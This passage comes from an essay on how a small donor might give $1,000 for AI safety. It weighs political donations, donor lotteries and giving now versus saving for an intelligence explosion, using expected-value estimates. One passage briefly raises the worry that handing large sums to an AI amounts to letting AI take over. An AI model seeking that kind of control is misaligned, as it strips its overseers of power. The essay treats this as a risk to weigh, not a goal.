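| Spending on the other side | More than $8.1 million from Leading the Future | $5 million for Connie Chan |
| Result | Lost the June primary | Won in November |

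Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light regulation. Micah Lasher led Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had been expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, according to Fortune (2026). He had also campaigned on AI safety, so a Bores victory might have changed less than donors hoped.

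Wiener beat Chan, whom the retiring incumbent, Nancy Pelosi, had endorsed (result projected by CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). His side outspent hers by more than three to one, so he would probably have won without any particular $1,000 donation.

Suppose every extra $1 million in direct gifts raises a candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points, an invented and probably generous figure. A $1,000 gift then raises it by one in 20,000. If the candidate, once elected, has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the gift saves about 0.4 lives in expectation, twice as many as the same gift would save through bed nets at $5,000 a life. To meet the tenfold standard, the candidate's chance of lowering the risk by that much would have to be about five percentage points higher than the opponent's,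 which is a lot to expect of one of 435 representatives.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political gifts, is more optimistic. He has estimated that the best donations to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as donations to the best 501(c)(4) groups, but he gave the figure in a forum comment without a calculation.

### Does the money win votes?

It is hard to tell from election results whether political spending works, because donors like to back candidates who are going to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, came to advertise a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called so far, with $74.7 million spent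 on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Their candidates might have done even worse without the money.

Field experiments are better evidence. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 of them and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on how people vote in American general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. These results are mildly encouraging for people who gave to Bores, but discouraging for anyone planning to give in the autumn before a general election.

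Political spending can also provoke a backlash. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over AI data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that hostility from both parties made AI super PACs change tactics before election day. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores prompted other wealthy donors to spend millions supporting him, and his opponents then accused him of being beholden to billionaires. If $8 million on each side mostly cancels out, neither side gains much except the attention of other politicians.

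Direct gifts from individuals attract less attention, but the government publishes them once a donor's total reaches $200, and reporters can easily find 45 donors from one company. The record may also count against a donor who later applies for a government job in AI policy. A more serious worry is that AI safety could come to look like a Democratic cause, which would make it harder to pass laws that need Republican votes. Public First runs a super PAC for each party, partly to avoid this. Anthropic's staff also have a PAC, which was expected to support candidates from both parties and had given them $198,250 by December 1, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026).

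### Money with no ties to AI companies

Critics predict that donors who own shares in AI companies will fund technical research the companies can use and avoid groups that want to stop the companies from building more powerful models. A donor without shares doesn't have this conflict of interest, and a group that relies on such donors can truthfully say it takes no industry money.

The gifts in 2026 are some evidence against the critics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. No other OpenAI employee gave as much, but three gave a total of $405,000 to committees that backed Bores (Mission Local). Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, funds work on AI speed limits, veto committees and off-switches through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

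But Anthropic supported SB 53, so its employees aren't opposing their employer when they give to the legislator who wrote it. OpenAI's staff did oppose their president's politics, though they were asking for rules their company could accept. Neither case shows whether shareholders would pay for a campaign to shut down frontier AI development, which could wipe out most of their wealth. Small donors who think such a campaign would help probably do have an advantage in funding it.

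### Opportunities that Coefficient Giving leaves to others

Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the AI grants it recommends to other donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. One reason is that Good Ventures turns down some projects that Coefficient Giving thinks are outstanding, such as certain conservative policy groups. Another is that the source of the money matters in politics. A group that works on European policy is better off with European funders, and many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

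That second reason can produce an informal match, where each dollar from someone else lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose the group does three times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. If a dollar of the marginal grant does 1 unit of good, the donor's dollar does 3 units, and moving a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal grant to the group adds 2 more. The donor's dollar therefore does 5 times as much good as a dollar of the marginal grant. If the group were no better than the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

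The estimate doesn't compare AI causes with health charities, so a donor has to make that comparison. If Good Ventures' marginal AI grant saves lives at $120 each, these opportunities save them at $24 to $60. If it saves them at $12,000 each, these opportunities save them at $2,400 to $6,000, which is about what it costs to save a life with nets. The estimate also predates the surge in AI funding. Coefficient Giving hasn't published the calculation behind it, and it hopes to attract other funders to the field. Coefficient Giving advises people who give at least $250,000 a year. A donor with $1,000 can look for the same kinds of funding gap, but without its help in judging the opportunities they find.

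### Small grants and local knowledge

A Coefficient Giving grant investigator responsible for $47 million a year has to award roughly $200,000 every working day. Spending a day on a $5,000 request is a poor use of that person's time, even if the request is excellent. A small donor who already knows the applicant doesn't need a day to investigate. For example, the donor may have seen a student's work and know that $1,000 of computing would let the student finish an experiment.

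Large funders can use some of this knowledge through regranting, which means giving several people who know a field a budget each to spend as they choose. Manifund, a platform that publishes its grants, works this way and can pay within days. It made 234 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's published AI grants averaged around $1.8 million. Small donors can also give to Manifund or to the Long-Term Future Fund, but they are then relying on the grantmakers' knowledge, which a rich donor can do just as well. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, for example, are now helping to pay for Lightcone Commons, a new fund of this kind that expects to give away $20 million in 2026.

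Someone who knows an applicant personally may also be too generous. It matters, too, whether other funders have already said no, because a harmful project can go ahead if just one donor misjudges it. Suppose ten donors each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If they decide independently, and any one of them can pay for the whole project, it has a 65% chance of going ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A donor can reduce the risk by asking why others declined.

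### Donor lotteries

Most small donors don't know of an overlooked project, and it makes little sense to spend weeks looking for somewhere to put $1,000. A donor lottery addresses this problem by pooling many gifts and letting one randomly chosen donor decide where all the money goes. People in the effective altruism movement have run these lotteries since 2016.

Suppose 100 donors each put $1,000 into a donor lottery. Each has a 1% chance of directing the full $100,000, so each still directs $1,000 in expectation. Now suppose 50 hours of research would let a donor find a project that does 50% more good per dollar.

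| | Each donor researches alone | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Total given | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total research time | 5,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Expected research time per donor | 50 hours | Half an hour |
| Gain from research, as extra giving | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If 50 hours of research would make a $1,000 gift worth $1,500, a donor giving alone would gain $10 for each hour of work. The winner of a $100,000 donor lottery would gain $1,000 an hour from the same improvement. A charity is also more likely to answer detailed questions from someone with $100,000 to give, and that much money can pay for a whole small project.

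A donor doesn't have to share the other entrants' values. Even if the other 99 would all spend the money on something the donor considers worthless, the donor still has a 1% chance of directing $100,000. The others would have spent their own money on it anyway.

The gain depends on the winner doing the research well. A winner who can't choose grants better than professional grantmakers should give the money to a fund, but the donors could have done that without a lottery. A lottery also wastes knowledge spread among many donors. If each of the 100 donors knew a different student who could make excellent use of $1,000, they would do better to give separately. And the winner can't use the pool to exceed the cap on gifts to candidates, because a charity usually holds the money and charities aren't allowed to fund campaigns.

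## Is it better to give now or to wait?

A donor who isn't sure where to give can invest the $1,000 and decide later. At an ordinary return of 7% a year, the money would take about ten years to double. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion, though, may also expect shares in AI companies to rise enormously and leave them with far more to give when it matters most. But many other donors to AI causes own those shares too, so they would also have more to give.

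### MacAskill's case for waiting

In July 2026, Will MacAskill argued on a podcast with Tom Davidson that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, not before it. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow a great deal, plausibly 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do.

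MacAskill thinks money could go further during the explosion than it does now, and that donors are mistaken to treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline after which their money will be useless. Today a charity that receives ten times as much money can't quickly hire ten times as many good people. If AI could fully replace human workers, the charity could expand by buying more computing power. Donors could also direct AI researchers towards work that companies neglect, such as defenses against engineered diseases or questions in population ethics. And as thinking became cheap, prices would shift in ways that large institutions were slow to notice, leaving "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapted faster.

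MacAskill's own main worry is that giving well on a large scale may require real-world experience that no amount of AI labor can speed up. A charity testing a new school programme, for example, has to wait for the school year to end, however many AI analysts it has.

Around 2019, before the current AI boom, the forum post *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don’t give now* argued that if AI advanced gradually, investors would have time to get rich from it and then give the money away. One reader replied that a donor might double their money over four years and then have only a year or two left to use it. Other readers doubted the high returns, since well-informed investors would already have bid up the price of any company they expected to do well.

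That doubt is stronger now that AI companies are so large. Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a hundredfold return would make the company worth $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. That could happen if AI made the world economy many times bigger, but a tenfold return is much easier to imagine.

### Five percent or half?

In August, Manifund published a reply by Carol N (2026), *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Carol N reports that MacAskill estimated in an unpublished draft that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30 to 50% instead. A donor with $10 billion would then give $3 billion to $5 billion by that date rather than $500 million. Under either figure, the donor would keep at least half the money until 2030 or later.

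The reply's main argument is that a donor who waits may end up giving a smaller share of total funding, even if their money grows. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until AI stocks have turned it into $10 billion. Later donors hold AI stocks too. If they would otherwise have given $100 billion a year, they will now give $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be only 1% of that.

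The tenfold growth doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both sides. The donor's share falls from 50% to 1% because so much new money arrives. But the example seems to compare this year's funding for a few causes with later funding for every cause, and much of the new money will go to causes such as medical research and the arts. How far the donor's share of AI safety funding falls depends on how much of the new money goes to AI safety.

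Carol N also argues that more money later can't replace the years new organizations need to work out what to do and earn people's trust, or the practice donors need. Gifts made now would therefore create better opportunities in one to five years. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks existing opportunities may be worth "hundreds of millions per year", and that the best spending now may be whatever lets donors give more, and faster, at the crucial time. The two sides disagree about how much ordinary giving already helps donors do that. Manifund has a stake in the question, since the reply suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting programme.

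Another objection to waiting is that people may no longer be in charge by then. MacAskill suggests that a donor could let an aligned AI run a foundation. Carol N replies that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and argues that people should spend the money while they still have power, for instance on elections that decide who governs during the explosion.

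In a reader's comment below the reply, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is quoted calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". He expects the extra money to do little, because by the time it is ready, humanity will either have lost or be winning with abundant funding. Carol N answered that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are enormously better than others. If so, money can be expected to matter even after the danger of extinction has passed, and it may be easier to see how to use it once the explosion has begun.

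Waiting looks worse for causes that AI might make unnecessary. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argues that people who expect abundance within 10 or 20 years should give much more now, because fewer causes may need charity afterwards. This is a good reason to fund malaria nets soon. It applies less to AI safety, because that work has to be done before the abundance arrives.

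### Kaufman and the Anthropic money

Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio usually gives away half his income. In December 2025 he considered giving more from his savings, because he thought Anthropic's employees might soon donate billions to the causes he cared about. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), he imagines a charity that will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he has $200,000, he can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

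With logarithmic returns, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as it would next year. To do the same good next year, it would have to grow to about $910,000. Kaufman also had a practical reason for giving now, because he knew from running a programme that expanding takes time and that early money could help a charity prepare for the rest.

Readers of Kaufman's post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several doubts:

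- Michael Dickens guessed that there was a 50% chance Anthropic would never sell shares to the public.
- Nick Laing expected many employees to become less generous once they were rich. He knew of surprisingly few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall.
- Vasco Grilo argued that large funders should already have moved money from years when it does less good to years when it does more. If they had, the next dollar would be worth about the same in both.
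- David Manheim pointed out that it depends on the cause. Anthropic's money probably won't help PauseAI, for example.

Anthropic listed in November 2026, earlier than the median date of June 2027 on a prediction market that Kaufman cited, and at five times the $300 billion valuation he had mentioned. Laing's doubt hasn't been resolved, because many employees still can't sell most of their shares. A donor deciding now is therefore in much the same position as Kaufman was.

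Julian Hazell's impression is that Coefficient Giving's technical grants did as much good per dollar after they grew, which gives Grilo some support. If that continued, donors would have little reason to hurry. But funders can smooth out only the changes they foresee, and as late as March even Coefficient Giving was unsure how much its AI grants would rise this year.

By Manheim's reasoning, if little new money reaches PauseAI, a gift saved for it will lose less of its value than one saved for technical research. But a campaign to stop companies from building a technology has to happen before they build it. And a donor who saved for it by buying AI shares would be helping, in a very small way, to fund what the campaign opposes.

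### The break-even point for $1,000

The percentages that MacAskill and Manifund discuss are for large donors. Forethought reports that MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Two differences support this view, though they may not be his reasons. Unlike spending $10 billion this year, spending $1,000 would not use up the best projects. And if large donors save, money will be scarce now and plentiful later, which gives everyone else a reason to give now.

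For the small donor, waiting pays if the investment grows faster than the value of a dollar falls. If the investment grows by a factor of R and annual funding for AI safety by a factor of G, then with logarithmic returns

good done by waiting ÷ good done by giving now = R ÷ G

Waiting breaks even when R equals G. If funding grows tenfold in three years, the $1,000 has to grow to $10,000, which takes a return of about 115% a year. If a dollar's value falls more slowly, in proportion to the square root of funding, 47% a year is enough.

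But R and G are linked, because much of the new funding will come from AI shares. Suppose AI safety's current funding stays at $1.5 billion a year, and new donors add some share of the $37 billion a year that they may give to all causes. Their gifts rise and fall with AI share prices. At $120 per life, giving the $1,000 now saves 8.3 lives. The table shows how many lives it saves if the donor invests it in AI shares and gives the proceeds later.

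| Share of new giving that goes to AI safety | AI shares stay flat | AI shares rise tenfold | AI shares rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 24 | 32 |
| 4% | 4.2 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

At a share of about 4%, the new donors would add as much as the field gets today. Above that, giving now does more good however high AI stocks rise, because other people's gifts grow along with the investment. Below it, waiting can do more good. At 1%, AI stocks need to rise by only a third for waiting to be better. The $120 starting price doesn't affect these conclusions, because a different price would change every figure by the same proportion.

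The earlier guess was that AI safety would get a few percent of the new money, perhaps up to 10%. Waiting is better at some shares in that range, and giving now is better at others. If shares of 1% and 10% are equally likely, waiting does more good when AI stocks are certain to nearly triple. If their growth is uncertain, the average return has to be higher. A one in ten chance of a twentyfold rise, with flat prices otherwise, has nearly the same average return as the certain growth. But waiting would then do about two-thirds as much good as giving now, because the donor would be rich only when other donors were too.

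Adding MacAskill's cheap AI labor changes the table less than one might expect. If a dollar buys a hundred times as much research, it does so for every donor. With logarithmic returns, the lower value of each piece of research then exactly offsets the extra research each dollar buys. Cheap labor favors waiting only if the donor uses it sooner or better than others do, or if doubling the amount of work does more good during the explosion than today. In the 10% row with a tenfold rise, a doubling during the explosion would have to do about 2.6 times as much good as one today. That is possible if the most important decisions come late, but research done now has longer to influence them.

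The donor could also hold the money in cash and give later. Yarrow Bouchard, another of Kaufman's readers, put the chance that AI is in a bubble at around 95%. If a crash halved current AI safety funding and the new money never came, $1,000 held in cash and then donated would save about 17 lives, twice as many as it would today. If AI shares rose tenfold instead and 10% of the new giving went to AI safety, the same cash would save only 0.3 lives. If these are the only two possible outcomes, holding cash is better than giving now when the chance of a crash is at least about 50%.

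### Will the donor still want to give?

Laing's point about windfalls also applies to savers. A donor who sets aside $1,000 and later finds $10,000 in the account may think of other uses for it. In the most favorable tenfold case in the table, where waiting saves 24 lives, waiting does as much expected good as giving now if the donor is only 35% likely to go through with the gift. In the other two rows, giving now is better even if the donor is certain to give later.

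MacAskill suggests that philanthropists bind themselves, for example by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. The closest option for a small donor is a donor-advised fund, though it only stops the donor from taking the money back. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich calls these funds "a scandal" because money can sit in them indefinitely, and notes that the firms running them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Alexander Berger is less worried because he believes the funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich replies that some people leave their money there for life despite that average.

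A binding commitment also makes it harder to act on a good reason for changing one's mind. For example, someone who put money into a donor-advised fund in 2024 and has since concluded that lobbying does more good than research generally can't spend that money on lobbying. A donor who waits to learn more needs the freedom to change plans, but that freedom also makes it easier never to give.
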